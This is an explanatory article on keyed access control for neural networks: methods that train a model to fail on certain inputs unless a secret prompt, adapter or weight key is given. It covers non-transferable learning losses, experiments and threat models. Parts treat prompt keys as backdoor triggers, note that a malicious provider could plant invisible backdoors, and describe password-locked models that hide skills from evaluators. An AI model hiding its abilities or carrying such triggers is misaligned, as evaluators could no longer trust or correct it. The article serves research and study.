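# Keyed access control for neural networks: hiding a model's ability on some inputs behind a secret prompt or adapter

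## What does it mean to lock part of a model behind a key?

Keyed access control is a way of training a neural network to work normally on some inputs but fail on others unless the user supplies a secret key. The key may be a phrase placed before the input, a small extra piece of network, or an instruction for rearranging the network's parameters. Everyone uses the same model, whether or not they have the key. A lock for text classification appeared in 2022, and versions for large language models followed from 2024. Their designers want to protect commercial models from unlicensed use or, in much of the later work, to keep sensitive abilities away from the general public.

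Zeng and Lu introduced the 2022 method in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, using an imagined service to motivate it. Regular users may run the service's model only on a limited set of data, while members may run it on anything. The operator could train the model to fail on the members-only data, but members would then need a second model that works on everything, which would double computing and storage costs. With a key, one network can serve both regular users, who lack the key (restricted users), and members, who have it (privileged users). A server that checks permissions could also use a single model, so the cost argument is strongest where such a check is impossible or too crude.

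### The model and its domains

Zeng and Lu's model is a classifier, a network that picks one label for each input from a fixed list. Its input is a pair of sentences, and it labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. The three labels are about equally common, so random guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

The classifier has two parts. The larger is BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It turns the sentence pair into a list of numbers called the internal representation. A much smaller network then converts this representation into a label. Training can lock the model on one kind of input by moving the representations of those inputs into a region where the small network has no useful rule, so its labels for them are worthless. BERT is already trained on general text, and Zeng and Lu fine-tune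 it, which means they train it further on their own task.

They built two kinds of key. A prompt key is a secret piece of text that restores the lost performance when placed before the input. An adapter key is a small trainable module added to BERT near the input, where it alters the numbers that represent the words before BERT processes them. It has about 99,000 parameters, 0.09% of BERT's size. Later work added the weight key, which changes or rearranges the model's parameters rather than its input.

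A domain, in the technical sense used here, consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of labels, and a joint probability distribution over the two. In this setting, the task and labels stay fixed while the distribution of inputs changes. Zeng and Lu took their domains from the collection of sentence pairs in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which were drawn from ten genres of English. The government and telephone genres use very different language for the same task. The government genre contains reports, speeches, letters and press releases from official websites, and one of its items concerns 8 million dollars of emergency housing. The telephone genre contains transcripts of conversations from 1990 and 1991. In one item, a speaker rambles about somebody noticing something funny, and the paired sentence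 contradicts this by stating that nobody noticed and it wasn't funny.

A model trained on labelled examples only from government text still does well on telephone transcripts from 1990. Zeng and Lu measured 81.0% on the first and 72.0% on the second, so ordinary training doesn't confine a model's ability to the domain it was trained on. Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a model to stay accurate on one domain (the source) while failing on another (the target). Zeng and Lu's version, unsupervised non-transferable learning (UNTL), needs no labels for the target domain. The genres are only stand-ins for free and paid inputs, and a real operator would have to find a distinction between the two that the network can also learn.

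### Four measurements

Three numbers describe the basic behaviour of a keyed lock: accuracy on the source domain, accuracy on the target domain without the key, and accuracy on the target domain with it. A fourth is easy to forget, namely accuracy on the source domain when the key is present. Together they fill in a permission table with two kinds of user and two kinds of input. For government text as source and telephone transcripts as target, Zeng and Lu report these accuracies, each an average over three training runs:

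| Training | Source, no key | Source, with key | Target, no key | Target, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0% | – | 72.0% | – |
| UNTL with prompt key | 80.8% | 76.8% | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| UNTL with adapter key | 80.1% | 80.2% | 33.9% | 71.4% |

Both locks reduce the restricted user to guessing on telephone transcripts and barely lower that user's accuracy on government text. The second column shows that a member who attaches the secret prompt to every input loses four points on text that was never locked, while the adapter key causes no such loss. Over all five genres in the experiment, the average loss with the secret prompt is also about four points, or 5% of the starting accuracy. To avoid it, the member's software would have to sort inputs by domain and add the prompt only where it helps.

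Published scoring schemes tend to omit this column. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compare methods on source accuracy (SA) and target accuracy (TA) and combine them as (SA + (100% − TA))/2, which suits methods that have no key. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Passive to Active*, a survey of ways to control the use of a model, ask for separate figures for authorised and unauthorised users but do not split them by kind of input.

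Accuracy near chance can also mislead. Zeng and Lu warn that their locked model tends to give the same label to every target input. If most of those inputs had that label, the model would score well without telling the inputs apart. Accuracy far below chance is no better for the owner than accuracy at chance, because a model can be reliably wrong only if it has somehow identified the right answer. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) therefore give no credit for pushing accuracy below chance.

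They also distinguish what a model outputs from what a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can still read out of its representations. If the outputs are at chance but the probe still recovers the answers, the lock has hidden the ability without removing it. Some hiding is unavoidable in a keyed lock, because a phrase of a few words cannot carry the ability itself. The ability that the key restores must therefore remain somewhere in the weights that everybody shares.

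### Who may use the model, and on what

Owners protect models for three purposes. One is to prove ownership after somebody has copied the model, usually with a watermark, which is a hidden pattern or behaviour that the owner can demonstrate. Another is to limit who may run the model, for instance by encrypting its parameters so that it works only with a secret key. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, objected that an authorised user can then apply the model to any data, and that anyone who obtains a leaked key can do the same. They proposed a third purpose, applicability authorization, which limits what data the model works on. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to fail for teenagers.

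The terminology is not settled. *Non-Transferable Learning* treats who may run a model as a question of authorisation, but *Say No to Freeloader* (2024), which covers the same family of methods, puts "Who can use the model" under ownership verification and "Where can use the model" under applicability.

A keyed lock combines the limit on users with the limit on data. Plain NTL closes the target domain to everyone, including the owner, and plain encryption gives nothing to a user without the key. Zeng and Lu's scheme gives every user the source domain, but only users with the key also get the target domain. An earlier method by Wang and colleagues did part of this. They trained a digit recogniser that scored 98.5% on one standard set of handwritten digits when a faint mask covered the image, and 11.6% without the mask. But the mask unlocks only one kind of data, and they left the question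 of whether an outsider could forge it to future work.

### Locking generalisation, knowledge or skill

The telephone lock blocks what the model generalised from government text, since the model never saw a labelled telephone example. Locks on language models more often cover something the model learned directly in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, lock stored knowledge, so that their model refuses medical questions unless it is given the key. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, lock skill. Their models solve programming or mathematics problems properly when a password is in the prompt and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They built these models to test whether safety evaluators can uncover hidden abilities, not to sell access, but the construction is the same. They say a model possesses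 a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and exhibits it if it performs well on the prompts at hand. Without the password, a locked model possesses the skill but does not exhibit it. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, use a weight key to lock several things in turn, including the Spanish language and 400 invented biographical facts.

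What counts as success depends on what is locked. A user without the key should score no better than chance with a locked classifier, get a refusal when asking for locked knowledge, and get only the weaker model's performance on a locked skill. Average performance is also a less useful measure when the locked material is dangerous or private. An operator who charges for telephone transcripts can tolerate a lock that fails on a few inputs, but a single correct answer to the wrong person may defeat the purpose of a lock on confidential facts.

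Locking also differs from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. Unlearning can, at least in principle, aim to erase what the model learned from that data, because no privileged user needs to keep access to it.

### A backdoor that the owner installs

A prompt key works like a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger in the input switches its behaviour, typically from correct to harmful. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for this behaviour. The model gives a special response U(x) if an activation test finds the trigger T in the input x, and its ordinary response f(x) otherwise. For a prompt key, the trigger is the key and the special response is good performance on the target domain. Liu and colleagues say they designed their key as a backdoor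 trigger.

A lock differs from an attacker's backdoor in that the owner installs it on purpose and its trigger turns on good behaviour instead of bad. Li and colleagues argue that intent and governance decide whether such a mechanism is a threat or a safety feature. This is partly right, but a customer who receives the finished model cannot inspect the seller's intent. Zeng and Lu concede that a malicious provider could use their method to plant an invisible backdoor and extract private information, and Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about NTL. The similarity to backdoors is also a problem for the owner, because attackers can take ideas for breaking locks from the large literature on finding and removing backdoors.

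### Whom the lock has to stop

The weakest attacker can only query the model, which is called black-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines query access as the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, as any customer of a hosted service can. Such an attacker can try to guess the key, reword inputs to resemble the source domain, or pool answers with other users. Vanagas and colleagues limit all their security claims to black-box attackers, including groups of users who work together. Two users with different restrictions can together obtain whatever either one can. Hong and colleagues list as an open question whether an attacker who cannot retrain an NTL model can still get past its restriction.

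Some attackers also have data. Hong and colleagues group these attackers by whether they have examples from the source domain, unlabelled examples from the target domain, or labelled ones. Labelled target examples help an attacker most directly but are often the hardest to get, which is also why Zeng and Lu designed a method that doesn't need them. Data are most dangerous when the attacker can retrain the model, but an attacker who can only query it can still use a few labelled examples to check whether a guessed key has worked.

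An attacker has white-box access when they hold the model's weights, which happens whenever a developer publishes the model, ships it inside a customer's device, or has it stolen. The attacker can then inspect the representations and fine-tune the network without being monitored by a server. Vanagas and colleagues say their mechanism does not withstand changes to the weights. El Feghali and colleagues designed theirs for published weights, which is a much harder setting.

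The last attacker is a member who gives the key away. In Zeng and Lu's scheme all members share one key, so a leaked copy opens the target domain to anyone, and there is no way to trace who leaked it. Xue and colleagues want each user to have a distinct identity that the model can check and that resists forgery and collusion, but nine of the 17 protection schemes in their 2023 table control access without distinguishing between authorised users. Individual keys would help to trace a leak, but a member could still keep the key secret, run other people's inputs and pass back the answers.

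## How is a model trained to fail on one kind of input only?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad. Non-transferable learning adds a term that makes the loss also fall when the network gets worse on the target domain. The keyed locks add further terms to the same loss.

### The original loss

The image classifier of Wang and colleagues has the same two parts as the BERT model: a feature extractor that produces the representation, and a smaller classifier on top. They train both parts together on this loss:

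S − min(β, α · T · D), where D = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

S is the average loss on labelled source examples, and T is the average loss on labelled target examples. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the two domains' representations are. In the experiments, the scaling factors α and α′ were both 0.1, and the caps β and β′ were both 1.0.

For an example with one correct label, the loss is −log p, where p is the network's probability for that label. This is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%, so lowering S makes the correct label more probable, as in any classifier. T is subtracted, so the total falls as T rises, and training makes the correct label less probable on the target domain.

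The caps are needed because −log p has no upper limit. If p on the target examples drops from 1% to one in a million, the answers are no more useless than before, but T rises from 4.6 to 13.8. Without a cap, training could keep lowering the total this way while accuracy on the source domain collapsed. Once the product reaches β, the subtracted amount is constant, and only S still affects the weights. Wang and colleagues say both caps keep the target loss and the MMD from dominating training and preventing it from converging. The scaling factors mattered less. In their test with one set of handwritten digits as source and another as target, target accuracy stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% as α varied from 0.01 to 0.5.

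A simpler loss, S − min(β, α · T), would also make the target answers wrong. But Wang and colleagues saw that training with it might change only the classifier on top and leave the extractor producing much the same representations for both domains. Anyone with a few labelled target examples could then repair the classifier and get the ability back. The repair would take little computation, since the classifier is often a tiny part of the model. In the text model that Zeng and Lu built later, the final layer has 2,307 of the 109 million parameters.

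Multiplying T by D removes most of the benefit of this shortcut. Suppose T is 5. If the two domains have almost the same representations, with an MMD of 0.02, the amount subtracted from the loss is 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. With an MMD of 1.26, it is 0.063. Spoiling the classifier alone therefore hardly lowers the loss, so the extractor also has to separate the domains.

On five sets of digit images, where guessing is right 10% of the time, training with the full loss reduced accuracy on the target data to between 6.8% and 19.1%. The largest fall was from 97.0% to 11.7%. Accuracy on the source data fell by between 1% and 2.3%.

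### How MMD measures distance

MMD starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel gives exp(−d²) for two points at distance d, which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The measure in both papers (strictly, the square of MMD) is then:

average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

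With a single point in each domain, the first two averages compare each point only with itself, so both are 1 and the formula reduces to 2 − 2 · exp(−d²). This gives about 0.02 at a distance of 0.1, about 1.26 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 2 at a distance of 3. The measure has then saturated, and moving the points from 3 to 6 apart adds only about 0.0002. The slope is steepest at a distance of about 0.7 and falls to less than a thousandth of its peak value by a distance of 3. Since training follows the slope of the loss, it effectively stops moving the points apart.

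A kernel of one fixed width would be equally insensitive to points that start far apart, and the long lists of numbers inside a network may well start that way. Wang and colleagues therefore used five Gaussian kernels, with widths from a quarter to four times a scale computed from the data. Using three or seven kernels made almost no difference.

Saturation also makes the cap on MMD nearly redundant, leaving the cap on the target loss as the effective limit. With the single Gaussian kernel in Zeng and Lu's formula, MMD can never exceed 2, so their cap of 10 could not take effect. Even with a sum of five kernels, MMD reaches 10 only at complete saturation.

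With many points in each domain, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can rise when the source and target groups move apart or when each group becomes tighter. The source group can't shrink to a point, because the classifier still has to separate its labels. The MMD term puts no such limit on the target group, so raising MMD also tends to draw all target inputs together and erase the differences that a classifier would need. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes this outcome of non-transferable learning (NTL), with the target data in a separate cluster far from the source data in both the outputs and the intermediate representations.

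### Training without target labels

The target loss T needs the correct label of every target example, because training has to know which answer to move away from. Zeng and Lu dropped T and put a domain classifier in its place:

S + β · B − λ · min(c, MMD)

B is the loss of the domain classifier, a single extra layer that takes the representation and predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Here β is a weight, not a cap, and Zeng and Lu set it to 0.5, with λ at 0.1 and c at 10. B and MMD use only the domain of each text, not the task's labels. An owner could therefore lock the model's ability on telephone transcripts after collecting a set of them, without paying anyone to mark which sentences contradict each other.

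Zeng and Lu adapted UNTL's domain classifier from domain-adversarial networks, which use it for the opposite purpose. Those networks train the feature extractor against the classifier to make the domains indistinguishable, so that what the model learns on one carries over to the other. UNTL trains the two together so that the extractor's representations make the domain easy to predict. Zeng and Lu added the classifier because MMD raises the average distance between two similar domains but may leave them overlapping at the edges.

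The loss needs no target labels, but the experiments used some to measure target accuracy. Zeng and Lu saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the largest difference between source and target accuracy on validation data. The validation sets held about 8,600 sentence pairs or more per genre. An owner with no target labels would need another rule for when to stop, such as waiting until the model gives nearly every target input the same answer.

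Both losses require examples of the target domain. To avoid needing them, Wang and colleagues also trained a generator to produce images at several chosen distances from the source images and used these as the target. A model with one digit set as its source kept its 98.9% accuracy on that set and scored between 11.0% and 20.8% on the four other sets, which it had never seen. The method worked less consistently when the source was synthetic digits: the model still read 39.2% of one set of handwritten digits correctly. Wang and colleagues expected that generating suitable data for non-image tasks would need different methods and could be hard.

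### Do the theoretical arguments hold?

Zeng and Lu support their loss with a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · d + J

Here d measures how differently models of a given type can behave on the two domains, and J is the lowest combined error that any one such model could reach on both. Researchers usually use the theorem to show that transfer will succeed, because the target error cannot be large if the source error is small, the domains are similar, and some model does well on both. Zeng and Lu instead train the model to increase d, which loosens the bound, and they suggest that this may raise the target error. In their experiments, the source error rose by about 1% on average, while the divergence, which they approximated with MMD, grew about tenfold.

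Raising the upper bound on a model's error does not by itself raise the error. The ordinary model trained on government text makes errors on 28% of telephone transcripts, which would satisfy a bound of either 40% or 90%.

The argument does not hold for every model. Suppose the ordinary government model had one extra number in its representation, 0 for government text and 100 for telephone transcripts, and the final layer ignored it. The domain classifier would make no mistakes and the two groups would lie far apart, but accuracy on telephone transcripts would still be 72%. The only part of the UNTL loss that would still push this model towards failure is the part of MMD that rises as the target group becomes more tightly clustered. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training produces a model that fails, and Zeng and Lu present this as a hypothesis to test.

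Wang and colleagues argue from information theory instead. The mutual information I(a; b) measures, in bits, how much knowing a tells you about b. Let x be the image, z its representation, y its label and n its domain. They want a representation that depends strongly on the domain, which means a large I(z; n), and they prove that:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

From this they conclude that training should reduce I(z; y | n), the information z holds about the label once the domain is known, and they reduce it for the target domain. This argument also relies on an upper bound, which here is normally too high to matter. With two equally common domains, I(z; n) cannot exceed one bit. If a representation holds ten bits about the image, and 3.3 of them identify which of ten digits it shows, the right-hand side is already 6.7 bits.

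They then state a theorem that a higher loss means the representation contains less information about the label. The proof assumes that the predicted label keeps all the label information in the representation, but the classifier that computes the prediction can discard some of it, as happens when training spoils only the classifier. The theorem also fails for a model that labels every 3 as a 4, every 4 as a 5 and so on. Its loss is very high, but the correct digit can always be worked out from its answer.

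Their argument for MMD is better. They argue that raising MMD to saturation increases I(z; n), under simplifying assumptions (equally many examples from each domain, spread symmetrically around a centre). They also trained classifiers to predict the domain from the representation after every round of training on digits, and the estimated information rose as expected. This is decent support for the claim that the representation comes to reveal the domain, but a model can reveal the domain and still answer correctly, as the example with the extra number shows.

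### The experiment on five genres

Zeng and Lu tested UNTL on five of the genres in the sentence-pair collection: articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Each genre had between 68,700 and 74,100 training pairs and just under 2,000 test pairs. Their representation was the 768 numbers that BERT computes at a special marker at the start of the input. They trained models for all 20 pairings of a source genre with a different target genre, using three random seeds for each pairing.

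Target accuracy fell to between 32.6% and 40.0%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The biggest change came with travel as source and government as target, from 80.4% to 34.6%. Source accuracy fell by about one point on average. Averaged over all the genres, the accuracies are:

| Training | Source | Target | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 75.0% | 3.3 |
| Original NTL loss, with target labels | 77.7% | 34.9% | 42.8 |
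| UNTL | 77.4% | 35.3% | 42.1 |
| UNTL without the domain classifier | 74.0% | 35.5% | 38.5 |
| UNTL without MMD | 76.6% | 43.1% | 33.5 |

Target labels helped very little. The original loss, which uses them, lowered the target score by less than half a point more than UNTL did. This is good evidence for Zeng and Lu's main claim, at least for genres as distinct as these.

The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its effect. Without MMD, accuracy on the target is about eight points higher. Without the domain classifier, accuracy on the target hardly changes, but accuracy on the source falls by more than three points. Zeng and Lu say the domain classifier sharpens the boundary between the domains, and their plots of the representations show a blurred boundary when either component is missing. Judging by the accuracies, the classifier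 seems to help mostly the source, perhaps because a blurred boundary leaves some source inputs on the wrong side. Even without MMD, though, accuracy on the target drops from 75.0% to 43.1%, so making the domains easy to tell apart caused most of the loss in practice, although in principle it need not cause any.

Locking worked least well when Slate was the source genre. An ordinary model trained on Slate did better on government documents (80.1%) than on Slate (73.8%). Locking other genres lowered the Slate model's accuracy on Slate articles by 2.3 points, the largest drop for any source. The highest accuracy left on any target genre was 40.0%, for the Slate model on government documents. Slate covers many subjects, so it probably overlaps with the other genres more than they overlap with each other.

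Zeng and Lu got similar results with Amazon product reviews, where the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion and the domains are product types. With three possible opinions and 4,800 training reviews per product type, target accuracy fell to between 33.1% and 34.9%, so the method doesn't require tens of thousands of examples.

### One answer for every target input

Some of the published figures reflect the locked model's tendency to give every target input the same label. With music reviews as the source and beauty product reviews as the target, accuracy was 33.3% in all three runs, which is what a constant answer gives when three labels are equally common.

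A constant answer also makes some of the less impressive figures hard to interpret. When Zeng and Lu applied the original NTL loss with Slate as source and fiction as target, accuracy was 38.0%, again with no variation between runs. The model may still have recognised a few fiction pairs, or it may have given them all the same label, which happened to be correct for 38% of them. A collection that is balanced overall can be slightly unbalanced within a genre.

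The problem is serious when the labels are very unbalanced. Suppose the locked domain is a set of bank transactions, 99% of which are legitimate, and the model labels them all legitimate. It scores 99% but detects no fraud. If it labelled them all fraudulent, it would score 1% and be just as useless. Zeng and Lu acknowledge that such data may need a different measure. A simple one is to calculate the accuracy separately for each correct label and average the results. A model that always gives the same answer is right on every example of one label and wrong on all the others, so with two labels it scores 50% however common each label is.

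Constant answers also reveal the lock. A restricted user who sends a hundred varied transcripts and gets the same label each time can tell that the model treats those transcripts as target inputs, even without knowing any of the correct answers.

### How later methods changed the loss

Most of the later work is on images. In *Model Barrier* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues criticised MMD because it compares averages over limited samples, and so overlooks outliers, and because it ignores labels, which can blur distinctions that the model needs on the source domain. Their method, CUTI-domain, replaces MMD with a focus on style, meaning features such as texture, brightness and background that do little to identify an object. It represents style by the mean and variance of the network's internal features. A small module gives target images the style of source images, which creates an intermediate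 domain between the two. Training alternates between making the model fail on this intermediate domain and on the real target. Because the model has to fail on inputs that closely resemble the source, it works on a narrower range of inputs.

Other methods changed what the model is trained to output on target inputs. The original loss only moves the model away from the correct label. According to the survey by Hong and colleagues, such open-ended maximisation can have trouble converging, and training converges better when the model is given a definite wrong answer to learn. DSO, from 2023, replaces each label with the next one in the list. SOPHON, from 2024, can instead train the model to give every label the same probability.

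These wrong answers differ in how much they conceal. Answers shifted by one label still reveal the right one to anyone who notices the pattern. More generally, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-transferable Pruning* that a high target loss may come from features that no longer distinguish the classes, or merely from wrong labels on classes that the features still separate. In the second case, an attacker can make use of those features by fine-tuning the model. The method therefore adds a term that falls when the average representations of the target classes move closer together and the examples within each class spread out. This term acts on the network's internal representations of the target data and not only on its final answer, but it again requires target labels.

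Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, argue that purely statistical measures of distance do not separate content from style, so the model may learn accidental links between a style and a label. Their method, H-NTL, first estimates content and style separately, then trains the model to represent source images by their content and target images by their style, which barely predicts the label. Like CUTI-domain, H-NTL relies on style and content being roughly independent. That is plausible for a photograph and a sketch of the same bicycle, but harder to define for a government report and a telephone call, where the topic, the wording and the relation between two sentences are mixed together.

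In *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning*, which takes a newer approach, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that doing well on the source conflicts with doing badly on the target when one network handles both, because the same categories appear in each. They leave the main network unchanged and train only small classifiers attached at several depths. Source inputs continue to a late classifier, where the features are informative, while target inputs leave at an early one, where the features carry little meaning. Inputs that leave early also take less computation.

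This arrangement looks good for a hosted service. For a published model, it seems to bring back the weakness that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid in 2021. The main network is unaltered, so someone who holds the weights could send target inputs on to a later classifier or attach a new one.

### Harder image collections

The figures in the original papers come mostly from small tasks with two to twelve labels. In the NTLBench benchmark, Hong and colleagues compared five methods on nine image collections, using the same network throughout and tuning each method separately. On a pair of ten-class collections of everyday photographs, the original NTL loss reduced target accuracy from 65.7% to 9.9% and source accuracy by about four points. H-NTL reached the same target accuracy but reduced source accuracy by only one point.

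Two collections were much harder. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of object in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 categories in six styles. These are the results before any attack for ordinary training and four of the methods (CUPI-domain is a later version of CUTI-domain):

| Method | Office-Home, source | Office-Home, target | DomainNet, source | DomainNet, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 9.9% |
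| NTL | 64.8% | 32.4% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| CUTI-domain | 56.7% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| H-NTL | 51.1% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.6% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

On Office-Home, the original loss barely lowered target accuracy, while CUPI-domain locked the target but also ruined accuracy on the source. CUTI-domain and H-NTL each roughly halved target accuracy and lost ten to fifteen points on the source, a loss few paying customers would accept. On DomainNet, three of the four methods destroyed most of the source accuracy, and H-NTL lost about a quarter of it.

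On DomainNet, ordinary training gets 67.9 on the benchmark's combined score, while H-NTL, the best of these four methods, gets 65.6. By this measure, the owner would have done better not to lock the model. This is partly because an ordinary model already gets only 9.9% of the target right, which leaves little accuracy for locking to remove.

Hong and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to balance the two aims on complex data. One cause may be the conflict that Luan and colleagues describe, since telling hundreds of categories apart requires detailed features, many of which will be useful in both styles. The network was also an old design used on 64-by-64-pixel images, and the two aims might be easier to reconcile in a stronger one.

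NTLBench does not include UNTL. Zeng and Lu's own tests used at most three labels, and it is unknown how well their method would lock a text classifier with dozens.

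## How does a secret prompt restore the lost performance?

A secret prompt restores performance on the target domain by changing the input so that the network represents a target text much as it represents a source text. The authorization patch in the first NTL paper worked in a similar way on images.

### A patch on the image

An ordinary digit recogniser scores 99.5% on handwritten digits with or without a faint patch like the one Wang and colleagues used. To make a model depend on the patch, they kept the NTL loss but changed the source and target data. The source data were the owner's images with the patch, and the target data were the same images without it, plus artificially generated variants with and without it. Training therefore pushes the model to fail if the patch is missing or the image is of the wrong kind.

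On five sets of digits, the resulting models classified between 88.9% and 98.9% of the patched source images correctly. Each model's average accuracy on the nine other combinations of digit set and patch was between 9.1% and 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Some models leaked access in ways these averages don't show. One model's source domain was handwritten digits on varied backgrounds. With the patch, it also correctly classified 42.7% of the plain handwritten digits used to make that set, compared with 9.5% without the patch, so the patch partly unlocked a related domain that the owner meant to keep closed. Another model, whose source domain was synthetic digits, correctly classified 33.7% of its source images without the patch.

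### Training with a third kind of input

Zeng and Lu needed a key only for the target domain, and they used one fixed sentence: "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." The bad grammar is deliberate, presumably because an odd sentence is less likely to appear in an ordinary input. The sentence is unrelated to the task. It stays the same while training changes how the network responds to it, so an owner who wanted a new key would have to train the network again.

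Adding the sentence to target texts creates a third distribution of inputs, next to the source and the bare target. Zeng and Lu train the network to represent the prompted target like the source and the bare target differently from both. The loss becomes:

S + β · B + λ · (α · MMD₁ − min(c, MMD₂))

S is still the loss on labelled source examples. MMD₁ is the distance between the prompted target and the source, and MMD₂ is the distance between the source and the bare target. Training lowers the total, so it shrinks MMD₁ and increases MMD₂. The factor α sets how much shrinking MMD₁ counts relative to increasing MMD₂. Minimizing MMD₁ needs no cap, because a distance cannot fall below zero. B is still the domain classifier's loss, but the classifier must now put the source and the prompted target in one class and the bare target in the other. In practice, Zeng and Lu also weight S to balance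 it against the distance terms.

The target texts still need no labels, because the classifier applies the rule it learned on the source to the prompted target. However, MMD compares the two groups as wholes, so it could be zero even if contradictions from the target landed where the source has its agreeing pairs. The domain classifier would not detect this mismatch either. The likely reason it doesn't happen is that an ordinary model already puts most pairs in the right place, as its 75.0% average on unseen genres shows, so training only has to preserve that arrangement. If the two domains had less in common, the same loss might match the wrong classes.

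One lock has government text as its source and telephone transcripts as its target. In one transcript, a speaker rambles about somebody noticing something funny, and the paired sentence contradicts this. Without the key, BERT turns the pair into 768 numbers that fall in the same region as other telephone text, and the final layer gives the pair the same label as nearly every other transcript.

With the key, BERT receives ten more words. Each of its layers mixes information between all the words of an input, so those ten can alter all 768 numbers. If the lock works as intended, the numbers fall among those of government pairs, and the final layer applies the rule it learned for those pairs and answers "contradiction". But even with the key, this model is wrong on about a third of telephone transcripts.

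### How much of the accuracy comes back

Over all 20 pairings of genres, average target accuracy was 36.0% without the key and 69.7% with it. An ordinary model scores 75.0%, so the key restored about 86% of the accuracy the lock had removed. Zeng and Lu describe the result as 7% worse than the ordinary model, a relative figure that corresponds to about five percentage points. The gap was about three points when the target was government documents or travel guides, five for telephone transcripts, seven for fiction and eight for Slate.

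Zeng and Lu suggest that the network has trouble telling prompted target texts from bare ones because they differ only in a few words at the front. The results are compatible with this explanation, since accuracy would be about 69% if the network treated one in seven prompted texts as bare and handled the others as well as an ordinary model does.

Their suggestion is less convincing as an explanation of why the prompt lowers accuracy on source texts (from 77.5% to 73.3% on average). A simpler cause may be that training uses source texts without the prompt and target texts with and without it, but no source texts with it, so nothing in the loss keeps accuracy up on that combination. Zeng and Lu also left that combination out when choosing among saved versions of the model. They scored each version by adding source accuracy to prompted target accuracy and subtracting twice the target accuracy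 without the prompt. Training on labelled source texts with the prompt in front would need no new data and might well remove the drop. Zeng and Lu did the equivalent for their adapter key, which causes no such drop.

The prompt key did better on Amazon reviews. In telling positive reviews from negative ones, with DVD, electronics or kitchen reviews as the source, accuracy with the key ranged from 1.7 points below an ordinary model's to 4.9 points above it. Each test set had only 200 reviews, so small differences mean little. With three possible opinions, an ordinary model trained on book reviews scored 55.0% on electronics, while the locked model with its key scored 60.3%.

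A locked model can beat an unlocked one because it was also trained on unlabelled electronics reviews, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Pulling a target domain towards a labelled source is a standard way to improve transfer. The locked model has the same advantage on the sentence pairs. An unlocked model with that extra training might score above 75.0% on them, in which case the locked model with its key would be more than five points behind.

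### What happens without MMD

Zeng and Lu also ran their ablation on the prompt key, with these averages over the genres:

| Training | Source, no key | Target, no key | Target, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt-key loss | 77.5% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Without the domain classifier | 76.9% | 39.5% | 69.5% |
| Without MMD | 70.3% | 41.6% | 40.8% |

The secret prompt works just as well without the domain classifier, although the model does slightly better on the restricted inputs when the prompt is missing. If MMD is removed instead, the prompt restores none of the lost performance, and source accuracy also falls by seven points.

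According to Zeng and Lu, the domain classifier can easily separate the inputs by the pattern of the prompt, while the representations of prompted and bare texts stay close together. Its boundary only has to put the prompted target on the source's side. A prompted text can be on that side and still be far from any source text, in a region where the final layer does no better than on the bare target. MMD₁ is the only term that directly rewards similarity to the source. The experiment removed this pull and the push together, so it doesn't prove that the pull is the part that matters, but accuracy on the bare target was already close to chance without either.

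### Does it have to be the right sentence?

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test with a wrong or partly correct prompt. The instructions published with Zeng and Lu's code list one script for evaluating the prompt-key model and mention no such test, so it is unknown whether the model responds to this particular sentence, to the word "password", or to any odd string of about ten words before the input.

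The training loss gives no reason to expect that only the exact secret prompt will restore performance. Target texts appear in training with that prompt or with no prompt, but never with a different one. The network can satisfy every term of the loss by learning to treat any unusual opening as the sign of a privileged user. Adding target texts with wrong prompts to the group without prompts would discourage this, but would require more computation. The 69.7% is evidence that the right prompt restores performance, but how many other prompts also do so is unknown until someone tests them.

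### Editing the image as a key

Later work on images does include tests with wrong keys. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, notes that model locking remains much less developed than watermarking. One of its main examples of model locking is ModelLock, in which the secret is an instruction for editing pictures.

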